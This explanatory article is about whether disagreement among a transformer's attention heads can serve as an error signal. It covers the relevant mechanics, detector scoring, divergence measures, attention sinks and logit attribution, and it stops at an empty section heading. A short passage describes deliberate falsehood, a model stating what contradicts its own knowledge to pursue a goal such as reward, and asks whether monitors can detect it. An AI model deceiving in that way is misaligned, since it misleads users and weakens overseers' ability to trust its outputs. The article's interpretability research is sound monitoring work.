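# Disagreement among attention heads as a sign of model error

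## What are attention heads, and why might their disagreement matter?

Attention heads are components of the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Each head gathers information from part of the text so far and passes it to the rest of the network. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, which together influence every word it produces. Language models can produce false sentences as fluently as true ones, so researchers have looked for signs of error inside the network. One possible sign is disagreement among the heads. They may push the model towards different answers more often when it is about to make a mistake. If so, a monitor could detect the disagreement during a single run, without a second model or knowledge of the right answer.

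### One question through a transformer

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" to study how models recall facts. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running version of this vector the residual stream. Every component of the network computes something from the residual stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream equals the original vector plus everything earlier components have added.

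The components are arranged in layers; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Only the heads move information from one token to another. A head working on the last token, "of", compares that token's vector with the vectors of the tokens up to that point and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. It might give "Colosseum" a weight of 0.7 and divide the remaining 0.3 among the other tokens. It then takes the weighted average of the vectors, transforms it and adds the result to the residual stream at "of". If x_j is the vector of token j and A_j is its weight, the head adds W_O W_V Σ_j A_j x_j, where W_V and W_O are matrices learned in training.

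Where a head attends is therefore separate from what it adds to the model's computation. Two heads can attend to the same word but push the model towards different answers, or attend to different words but push it towards the same answer.

Later layers work on what earlier layers have written, so a computation can take several steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found internal activity representing Texas as a step between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut that ran alongside the two-step route, so even a simple answer can have more than one source.

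After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at "of" into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, giving token i, with score z_i, a probability of exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The model outputs the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

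Because the final vector is a sum, and the step from vector to scores is close to linear, researchers can work out how much a single head raised or lowered the score of "Italy". This method is called direct logit attribution. Chughtai and colleagues used it on Pythia-2.8b, an open model, and found three kinds of head. Some read from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words linked to the building, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read from "country of" and raise the scores of country names in general, including Spain, largely regardless of the building. A third group does both. Most of these contributions are not enough on their own to determine the answer.

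Adding the outputs of several heads can single out a word that no head singles out alone. Suppose one head adds 2 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and another adds 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain". Together they give "Italy" 4 points and the other two words 2 points each. If these three words were the whole vocabulary, "Italy" would get a probability of about 79 percent.

### Why a split might be a warning

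If five doctors examine the same scan and all reach the same diagnosis, the patient has more reason to trust it than if they split three to two. The research applies the same intuition to attention heads. An answer that many heads support should be fairly secure, but if it only narrowly beats an alternative supported by different heads, the model could easily have produced the alternative instead.

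Developers train all the heads together, rather than as separate experts who vote, and training adjusts them according to the whole network's prediction. No head has to be right by itself. A head that promotes "Spain" after a question about the Colosseum still helps by narrowing the field to countries. Some heads routinely promote irrelevant words. Chughtai and colleagues found one that promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Heads also aren't independent of one another. A head in layer 20 works on a vector that already contains the output of layers 1 to 19, so its agreement with earlier heads may do little more than repeat their output. Researchers can sensibly test whether heads differ more than usual for that kind of text when the answer is wrong.

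It is not obvious that disagreement among attention heads should signal an error. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not recognise. Activity that favoured naming a sport competed with activity that favoured declining to answer, and the model correctly declined despite this conflict. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the familiar name reduced the conflict by partly suppressing the activity for declining. As a result, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. These are selected examples, and the researchers say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the examples do show that an error can come with less conflict as well as with more.

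### Three ways to be wrong

Researchers use the word hallucination for any fluent output that is false or unsupported by the given source. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, argue that the word lumps together failures with different causes. They define a confabulation as an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C on one run and incorrectly name KRAS G12D on the next.

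Other false answers are stable, such as a common misconception that a model learned from its training data and repeats every time. In a deliberate falsehood, by contrast, the model makes a statement that conflicts with its own information in order to pursue some goal, such as a reward.

Heads are most likely to disagree when a model confabulates, because nothing in the network strongly favours one answer. When a model repeats a learned misconception, the heads may agree just as they do when it states a fact, leaving no disagreement to detect. When a model states a deliberate falsehood, one part of the network may contain the true answer while another produces the false one, but this would not necessarily appear as disagreement between heads.

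In practice, deception can be hard to separate from other errors. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models each trivia question six times and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time. Then they changed the surrounding prompt. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Across models and prompts, between about 4 and 14 percent of the known answers became false. *HACK* calls these answers "dishonest" because they contradict what the model knows, but the prompt in the Greenland example asked for the truth, and nothing rewarded a lie. A detector that responds to any gap between known and stated answers would flag this error as well as deception.

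### What output probability misses

The easiest warning sign to obtain is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. This works fairly well after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Answers with a probability of 70 percent then tend to be right about 70 percent of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, tends to weaken that match.

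In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with an average probability per token of at least 0.95. The original models made between 38 and 104 such errors each, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061. Part of the rise came from the chat format, but without it three post-trained models still made between 4 and 14 times as many confident errors as their originals. For Mistral-7B, one of the five models, the counts imply that about 4 percent of the answers at or above the 0.95 threshold were wrong before post-training and about 25 percent afterwards.

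Asking a model the same question again often fails to reveal a confident error. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a model had confidently got wrong, 68.4 percent of the errors recurred identically. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance in the post-trained models.

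Missing knowledge does not explain all of this. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that a model had shown it could answer. In the original Mistral model, about a fifth of the wrong answers had a first-token probability of 0.5 or higher. In the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth reached 0.9.

Output probability can also mislead in the other direction, because it applies to tokens rather than meanings. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a total of about 50 percent to the first tokens of the cathedral's various names, such as "Saint" and "St". The start of "Moscow" got only 31 percent, but that was more than any one of those tokens got, so the model produced the wrong word.

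Output probability is still useful. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors make up only about 5 to 16 percent of the post-trained models' errors. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also reports a strong link between output probability and accuracy, and in one small model, further supervised training after reinforcement learning restored much of the lost calibration. The case for looking at heads rests mainly on the confident errors, because a head-based signal that only finds mistakes to which the model already gave a low probability adds little to the output probability already available with every answer.

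### How researchers score a detector

A detector scores each answer by how suspect it is. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose a detector scores seven answers. The two wrong ones get 5 and 7, and the five right ones get 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. That makes ten pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer scored 5 outranks three right ones, and the one scored 7 outranks four, so the detector orders seven of the ten pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.7.

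Subtracting every score from 10 reverses the order of each pair, so the AUROC becomes 0.3. The scores still carry the same information, and anyone who knows that low scores now indicate errors can reverse them to recover the 0.7. Van Dijk (2026) reports a real example in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*. As a check on a head-based detector, van Dijk tested whether answer length alone indicates that an answer is right, and got an AUROC of 0.36. Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length used as a sign of error would score 0.64.

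However, researchers have to know beforehand whether more disagreement points to an error or to a correct answer. A researcher who decides this after seeing the test results can make pure noise look slightly useful, because reversing the direction turns an accidental score of 0.46 into 0.54. If heads disagree more on errors in one model and less on errors in another, a monitor with a fixed rule will do worse than chance on one of them, however strong the effect is in each.

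A detector with a good AUROC can also raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that flags 80 percent of the wrong answers and 20 percent of the right ones raises 260 alarms, of which 180 are false.

### What a probe is

Many detectors learn a direction from examples instead of fixing it in advance. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on values from inside a model to predict, in this case, whether an answer is right. The language model stays unchanged.

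Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer is right. They ran five models on question sets with known answers, using 50,000 training questions from each set, and labelled every response right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. For every head they recorded its attention entropy, a measure of how widely the head spreads its attention. The probe multiplies each head's entropy by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. A penalty during training pushes many weights to zero, so only the more useful heads count. About 10,000 labelled examples were enough to train the probe.

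The average AUROC was 0.88 on new questions from the same set, but fell to 0.76 on question sets that the probe had not seen in training. Such a probe also needs access to the model's internal values, which companies usually do not provide when they offer a model only as an online service.

A successful probe shows only that its inputs carry information about correctness. Ostmeier and colleagues' probe does not compare heads with one another, so its success is not direct evidence about disagreement. The probe may partly be detecting how difficult the question is, since a version that used only the question, before the model began its answer, still reached 0.74.

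## How is disagreement between heads measured?

Researchers can compare attention heads by where the heads attend or by which answers their outputs make more likely. Comparing attention is simpler because each head's attention weights already form a probability distribution.

### Comparing where heads attend

When a layer with H heads processes a token, head h gives weight p_h(i) to each token i. The average weight over all heads is m(i) = (1/H) Σ_h p_h(i).

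Mean pairwise cosine similarity treats each head's weights as a vector and averages the cosine of the angle between every pair:

C = 2 / (H(H − 1)) × Σ_{h<k} (p_h · p_k) / (‖p_h‖ ‖p_k‖)

C is 1 when all heads distribute their attention identically and 0 when no two heads attend to the same token, so a low value means disagreement. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses C to find backdoors, hidden triggers planted by an attacker, in image models. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) calculates each head's average similarity to the other heads in the layer to find answers that a source text does not support.

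Other measures use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i)). It is zero when two distributions match and grows when p puts weight where q has little. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, study models that describe images and compute the mean KL divergence from each head to the average:

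D = (1/H) Σ_h KL(p_h‖m)

Statisticians also call D the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the H distributions. It cannot exceed ln H, about 3.47 for 32 heads. Matys and colleagues use a related quantity, the Jensen–Shannon distance between a single head and the average:

d_h = √(½ KL(p_h‖r_h) + ½ KL(m‖r_h)), where r_h = (p_h + m)/2

Heads can also differ in how widely they spread their attention. The attention entropy of head h is E_h = −Σ_i p_h(i) ln p_h(i), and DetectViT's other score is the variance of this entropy across heads, where Ē is the mean:

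V = (1/H) Σ_h (E_h − Ē)²

The table applies these formulas to three pairs of heads, each attending to two tokens.

| Attention of the two heads | Cosine C | Mean distance d_h | Mean KL D | Entropy variance V | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.102 | 0.034 | 0.611 |

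Entropy variance measures how much heads differ in how focused they are, so it misses heads that are equally focused on different things. It is zero even for the pair that conflicts most. DetectViT combines it with cosine similarity because a conspicuous trigger makes nearly all heads focus on one spot, while a faint trigger spread over the whole image affects some heads more than others.

### Conflict or vagueness?

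Some researchers average the heads' attention, then take the entropy of the result. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) scores the tokens of a model's response this way. Li and colleagues do the same for image descriptions and treat high entropy as a sign that the heads are inconsistent.

Expanding the logarithm in D shows what this entropy contains:

D = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_i p_h(i) ln p_h(i) − (1/H) Σ_h Σ_i p_h(i) ln m(i)

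The part before the minus sign is the heads' average entropy with its sign reversed, −Ē. In the rest, ln m(i) is the same for every head, so averaging over heads turns p_h(i) into m(i). What remains is −Σ_i m(i) ln m(i), the entropy of the average, written E(m). Therefore

D = E(m) − Ē

Disagreement between heads equals the entropy of their averaged attention minus the average entropy of the individual heads. The entropy of the averaged attention is therefore the sum of how widely individual heads spread their attention, on average, and how much they disagree.

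If two heads have attention weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each has an entropy of 0.325 nats. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and the difference of 0.368 nats is their disagreement. If both heads have weights of (0.5, 0.5), each has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so their disagreement is zero. The averaged attention is the same in both cases, so nothing calculated from it alone can distinguish heads that focus on different places from heads that all spread their attention evenly. Li and colleagues found higher entropy in the averaged attention for hallucinated objects, which could reflect either.

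*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports two entropies for an image model trained to make its heads specialise. The average entropy per head was lower than in the original model, DINOv2, but the entropy of the averaged attention was high. Each head concentrated on a small region, and together the heads covered much of the image. Someone who saw only the averaged attention could have mistaken this specialisation for a lack of focus.

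The same problem arises when researchers average over examples. D cannot be negative, so averaging attention before taking the entropy never gives a lower value than averaging the entropies. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, warns that averaging the attention first overstates how diffuse it is.

Van Dijk's detector uses KL divergence to compare each head's attention with a uniform distribution over the t available tokens, not with the attention of other heads. This divergence equals ln t − E_h, where E_h is the head's attention entropy, so it measures how focused a single head is.

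### Which layers and tokens to compare

Heads in the same layer read the same vectors, so their attention weights are directly comparable. Between layers, the vector at "Colosseum" changes as components add to it, so two heads that attend to the word equally may retrieve different information. Comparing layers also requires choosing which heads to pair. *RealFormer* (2020) measured the divergence between each head of BERT-Base, an early language model, and the head with the same number one layer below. But the paper also proves that reordering the heads within a layer of a standard transformer gives an equivalent model, so head numbers in such a model are arbitrary. Comparing all pairs, or each head with the average, avoids relying on these numbers.

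A measure that compares heads only within each layer still has to combine the layers' values into one score. Li and colleagues average over layers, while DetectViT takes the highest value. If D rises by 0.32 in one layer out of 32, the average rises by only 0.01. The maximum may rise by the full 0.32, or not at all if another layer's value remains higher.

The choice of tokens can matter even more. Matys and colleagues count only attention to the source passage, since they want to know whether the answer relies on it. These weights add up to less than 1 because heads also attend to the instructions, the question and the answer so far. For the Jensen–Shannon distance, Matys and colleagues keep the leftover attention as one extra entry. Li and colleagues, who count only attention to image tokens, instead rescale each head's weights to add up to 1 before computing D.

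After rescaling, D depends only on how the heads distribute their attention within the passage. If attention outside the passage is kept as an extra entry, D also depends on how much attention each head gives the passage. Suppose two heads each give 10 percent of their attention to a passage of two tokens, one splitting it 9 to 1 and the other 1 to 9. After rescaling, they match the conflicting pair in the table, and D is 0.368. With the other 90 percent as an extra entry, D is 0.037. The extra entry can also make D larger. If one head gives the passage 80 percent of its attention and the other gives it 10 percent, and both spread it evenly over the passage, D is zero after rescaling and 0.275 with the extra entry.

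Text length affects the scores because the maximum entropy over N tokens is ln N. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* corrects for this by dividing by ln N, and also tests versions that use only the largest weights or the first 256 positions. The share of attention on a passage tends to fall as the answer grows, so Matys and colleagues also give their classifier the passage's share of the total text.

A model computes its attention weights before it selects a token, so those weights don't depend on which token it selects. Matys and colleagues therefore describe each token with the weights from the following step, when the token is part of the input. A monitor meant to warn before the token appears would have to use the earlier weights.

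Sometimes the weights are not available, because fast attention software such as FlashAttention gains its speed by never building the full table of weights. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that edit attention weights can run up to 2.4 times slower because they need that table. Some newer models have few weights to compare. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) notes that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a softmax weight for each token. Comparing softmax weights would cover only the other 24 layers.

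### Attention to the first token

A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. Heads often put the excess weight on the first token, which usually carries little meaning. Su, Zhang and colleagues call a token that absorbs attention this way an attention sink in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). They report that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 percent of heads in Llama and other common models. In the baseline model of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), the first token received 46.7 percent of attention on average and 83 percent in one layer.

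Shared attention to the first token can hide disagreement between heads. Suppose two heads each give 90 percent of their attention to the first token. One splits the remaining 10 percent 9 to 1 between two other tokens, and the other splits it 1 to 9. The cosine similarity between the two heads' attention is 0.99, but it drops to 0.22 when the first token is excluded.

Dropping the first token and rescaling the rest, however, discards how much attention each head gave to the first token. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes sinks whose value vector, the information a head retrieves from a token, is close to zero. By attending to such a sink, a head can add almost nothing for one token and still contribute for another. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) expresses this as a gate, where the head's output is roughly the output from the rescaled weights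 multiplied by the share of attention not on the first token. Rescaling removes the gate, so a head with 1 percent of its attention on meaningful tokens counts as much as a head with 90 percent.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested how much such heads matter by removing heads one at a time from three models and measuring accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Removing the heads with the most attention on the first token barely changed the results, although removing heads from the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where attention to the first token was also high, lowered its accuracy somewhat. Much of the disagreement among these heads is therefore unlikely to affect the answer. One remedy would be to weight each head by its gate when computing m, Ē and D. The identity still holds if all three use the same weights.

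Some newer models have a gate on each head's output, which reduces the need for the first token to act as an attention sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, the gate cut the first token's share of attention in the most affected layer from 83 to 4 percent. Because the gate acts after the attention weights, the weights in such a model no longer show whether a head contributes almost nothing. A rule for handling the first token in one model may therefore not work in another.

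### Why attention weights can mislead

The first token is an extreme case of a general problem. A head can attend strongly to a token and take little from it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure the contribution of token j through one head as

c_j = p_h(j) × (‖v_j‖/‖o‖) × cos(o, v_j)

Here v_j is the vector the head would add if it gave token j all its attention, and o is the combined output of all heads in the layer. A contribution is large only if the weight is high, v_j is long, and v_j points in the same direction as o.

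To compare this measure with simpler ones, they removed the tokens that each measure ranked as most or least important and recorded how much the models' predictions changed. Across four language models, contribution weights were the most reliable guide to which tokens mattered, and raw attention weights were the least reliable. They left sink tokens out of this main test, so the advantage does not come only from handling the first token better. A head's share of the layer's output is the sum of c_j over all tokens. These shares add up to 1 across all heads, but a single head's share can be negative, which means that its output opposes the combined output.

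Heads with similar attention can differ in importance. In the TabPFN study, two heads in the same layer both had a normalised attention entropy of 0.22 on one dataset. Removing one had almost no effect, while removing the other had the largest effect in the experiment.

### Comparing which answers heads favour

Direct logit attribution, which Chughtai and colleagues used on the Colosseum prompt, applies the model's scoring step to the output of one head. The model scores token y by multiplying the final residual vector by a learned vector u_y. In the notation used earlier for a head's output, head h adds

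s_h(y) = u_y · W_O W_V Σ_j p_h(j) x_j

to the score of y. The formula includes the attention weights but also what the head does with the information it retrieves. It leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the vector before the model computes the scores. Researchers can hold the scale fixed at its value in that run.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates the difference between a head's attention weight and its effect on the answer's score. In its example, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a passage when the right answer is the name "Yuki". One head gives the phrase a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the score of "Yuki", while the other gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the score.

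They then disabled the 50 heads in Qwen3-8B that contributed most to correct answers from the relevant passage. Overlap with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.401 to 0. When they ranked heads by attention alone and kept the rest of the method the same, overlap fell to 0.148. Ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by output in two of the other five models, and better in Gemma-3-27B. Ranking by output was more consistent across models, but attention still carries much of the information.

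*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) compares a head's scores for two answers by taking their difference, S_h = s_h(a) − s_h(b). The sign shows which answer the head favours, and the size shows how strongly. Only differences between scores affect the output, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In that study, one answer comes from the supplied text and the other from the model's memory. When the candidates are not known in advance, a researcher can use the model's two most probable next tokens.

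Suppose the differences S_h for four heads are +1.2, +0.9, −0.8 and −0.7. They add up to +0.6, the same sum as four heads at +0.15 each. If nothing else in the network distinguishes the two answers, the model favours answer a by about 65 to 35 in both cases. The output therefore can't be used to tell strong conflict from weak agreement, just as averaged attention can't be used to tell conflict from vagueness. The spread of S_h across heads does differ between the two cases, with a standard deviation of about 0.91 in the conflict and zero in the weak agreement.

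These calculations have to use scores rather than probabilities. *TPA* (2025) points out that heads' separate effects on probability do not sum to their combined effect, because softmax is not linear. In the earlier example with Italy, Rome and Spain, either head alone raises the probability of "Italy" from 33 to 47 percent, a gain of about 14 points, but both together raise it by 45 points.

Heads' contributions can also have opposite signs when each head is useful. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes attention heads in a Sudoku model that lower the scores of digits already present in a column and raise those of missing digits. Other heads do the same for rows and boxes. One head may raise the score of a digit that another lowers, and their combined output still leads to a legal move.

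Direct logit attribution also measures only a head's direct effect on the final scores, not its influence on later components. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a head in the first layer of a small four-layer model whose output later heads largely erased. After the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top" when measured this way. The apparent preference remained when they gave the head input from unrelated text, so it did not depend on the prompt. The heads that erased its output appeared to favour "top". A disagreement score would count this as a conflict about the answer, although the later heads were only removing the earlier head's output. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one model, but Elhage and colleagues had already seen hints of such erasure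 in other transformers.

Removing a head can also change the output by less than its attributed contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that later components partly compensate for the loss, and that the change in layer normalization alone can offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over varied prompts and checking the attribution by activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity from another run to see how the output changes.

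## Why do heads disagree when nothing is wrong?

Some disagreement between attention heads arises because training gives them different jobs. Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, tried to strengthen this effect because the standard design doesn't guarantee that heads learn different things. They trained translation models with an extra reward for differences between heads. In separate versions, they rewarded heads for attending to different words, drawing on different information, or producing outputs that pointed in different directions.

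BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. A Chinese-to-English model with eight heads per layer scored 24.13. Rewarding the heads for producing different outputs in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, raised the score to 24.78. Rewarding them for attending to different words raised it only to 24.42. Rewarding different outputs in every part of the model raised it to 24.85. An English-to-German model improved from 27.64 to 28.51, almost matching a larger model that trained at little more than half the speed.

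The heads already differed a good deal without the reward. The paper's measure of output disagreement has a maximum of 1. It also compares each head with itself, so eight heads with perpendicular outputs would score about 0.88. The ordinary model scored 0.881, and the reward raised this to 0.997. But these results compare whole models, so they don't show that a model translates a sentence better when its heads differ more on it.

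Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found that different attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct do different jobs. They applied the model's scoring step to each head's output to find the ten words that head promoted most. After "The capital city of Japan is", one head in layer 16 promotes words that describe the task, such as "cities" and "towns", while other heads promote "Tokyo". On average, 73 percent of the heads that described a task were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few examples. Strengthening these heads led more of the other heads to promote the right answer.

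A measure that compares the word each head promotes most would count "cities" and "Tokyo" as a disagreement, although both heads contribute to the same answer. Comparing how strongly each head promotes two candidate answers, such as Tokyo and Kyoto, should avoid most of these false disagreements, because a head that promotes "cities" is unlikely to promote one candidate much more than the other.

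### Prompts that support two answers

Heads oppose each other more directly when direct logit attribution shows that one raises the logit of an answer and another raises the logit of a rival answer. Researchers can cause this by putting a false statement in the prompt.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads, on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The prompts used only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. When the false statement was included, the model gave the false answer 96 percent of the time. A few heads in the later layers strongly favoured "Google" over "Apple". Two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, lowered "Google" relative to "Apple" and supplied about 70 percent of all the opposition to "Google" in the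 network.

Both groups of heads attended mainly to the word "Google", but the opposing heads used it to lower the score of "Google" rather than to raise the score of "Apple". Comparing attention weights would therefore have shown agreement between heads with opposite effects. Removing both opposing heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13 to 0.65 percent, while multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised that share to about half. The prompt asks for a redefinition, so "Google" is a reasonable answer, and the heads disagreed while the model was mostly doing what the prompt asked.

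Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, created a similar clash by telling models, for example, that the capital of France is Rome and then asking for the capital. They estimated how much each of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL mattered for each answer. In the middle and later layers, some heads mattered mainly for the remembered answer, Paris (memory heads), and others mainly for the prompt's answer, Rome (context heads). GPT-2 XL gave the remembered answer to 59 percent of the questions and the prompt's answer to 41 percent. Disabling memory heads made it rely more on the prompt, and disabling context heads had the opposite effect.

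Later studies looked at newer models and other kinds of conflict. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models several solved examples and had them infer the rule, such as an arithmetic operation. They then changed one example to follow a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58, and it still fell when correct examples outnumbered the corrupted one by seven to one. When the corruption made Qwen3-4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted example's rule 81 percent of the time.

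Jiao and colleagues also asked for the rule itself and applied the model's scoring step to its late layers. In one late layer, the correct rule had a probability of 0.39 and the corrupted rule 0.22, compared with 0.53 and 0 when all the examples were correct. On average, the corrupted rule gained probability but the correct one stayed ahead. Some late heads lost much of their preference for the correct rule when the corrupted example appeared. Finding these "susceptible heads" requires comparing the same head on clean and corrupted prompts, which a monitor can't do during a single run.

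Contradictory instructions are another source of conflict. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) built 120,000 prompts with incompatible demands, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five, and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In some, one demand was in the developer's system prompt, which should take priority, and the other was in the user's message. In others, both were in the user's message, with one attributed to a majority of people and the other to a minority.

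For each prompt, Zeng calculated how much the heads' attention to each instruction raised or lowered the score of the first token in the response. The two instructions had opposite effects in 25.61 percent of the conflicts between system and user, and in 16.42 percent of those between majority and minority. Of these, the system instruction raised the token's score in only about 11 percent of the system-user conflicts, while the majority's instruction raised it in about 72 percent of the majority-minority conflicts.

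These percentages do not measure disagreement between heads, because Zeng added up the contributions of all heads before comparing the two instructions. Heads that responded in opposite ways to the same instruction therefore cancelled out. Even with this method, most contradictory instructions pushed the first token in the same direction, perhaps because a long answer and a short one can begin with the same word.

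A prompt can also be ambiguous without containing a contradiction. Yang and colleagues gave a model pairs of products and their makers, but included "Hwasong-6: North Korea", where "North Korea" could be either the maker or the country. For the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". On such prompts, the heads for the intended task were less active and those for the competing task were more active. Competition between heads accompanied errors here, but the ambiguous prompt may have caused both.

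### Heads that lower an answer others promote

The two heads that opposed "Google" in GPT-2 small also suppress answers in ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 7 in layer 10. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. The paper estimates that this copy suppression accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

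The head can lower the score of a correct answer in the same way. In a standard test, the model reads that John and Mary went to the store and has to complete "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". Three heads copy "John", the correct answer. The two suppressing heads then lower its score, but not enough to change the model's answer.

This opposition may help prevent overconfidence. Training penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Raising the probability of a right word from 0.98 to 0.99 reduces the penalty by only 0.01. If the word is wrong and the true word has all the remaining probability, the same change increases the penalty by 0.69. Most heads in GPT-2 small make the model more overconfident, but head 7 in layer 10 makes it less so. McDougall and colleagues see this calibration benefit as one possible reason such heads form, alongside the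 need to correct crude copying.

Evidence from training supports the link with copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, ran the same kind of name test on Pythia models throughout training. Heads that copied the giver's name, which appears twice and is the wrong answer, developed first. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7 percent of the time, worse than guessing. At that point, the head that would later suppress the repeated name gave it less than 1 percent of its attention.

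Accuracy recovered as suppression developed. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the mature head's weights into early versions of three models, which widened the gap between the right and wrong names' scores by 35 to 68 percent of its total gain over training. Too little opposition contributed to the errors in these models.

A head can also help to reject one answer without supporting its replacement. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3-12B-IT in which negating the prompt changes the answer from "Red" to "Blue". One head lowers the score of "Red" but promotes words related to black. Judged by the words it promotes most, this head disagrees with the final answer, although it helped to move the model away from "Red".

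*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares successful and failed attempts to follow an instruction not to use a particular word. The attention layers together lowered the forbidden word's score by 1.2 when the model succeeded and by 0.8 when it failed. The MLPs raised the score by 9.7 in successful runs and 12.4 in failed ones. Attention therefore opposed the MLPs more strongly when the model succeeded, but the MLPs' contribution differed more between the two outcomes. These totals do not show how much individual heads disagreed.

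### Components that compensate for one another

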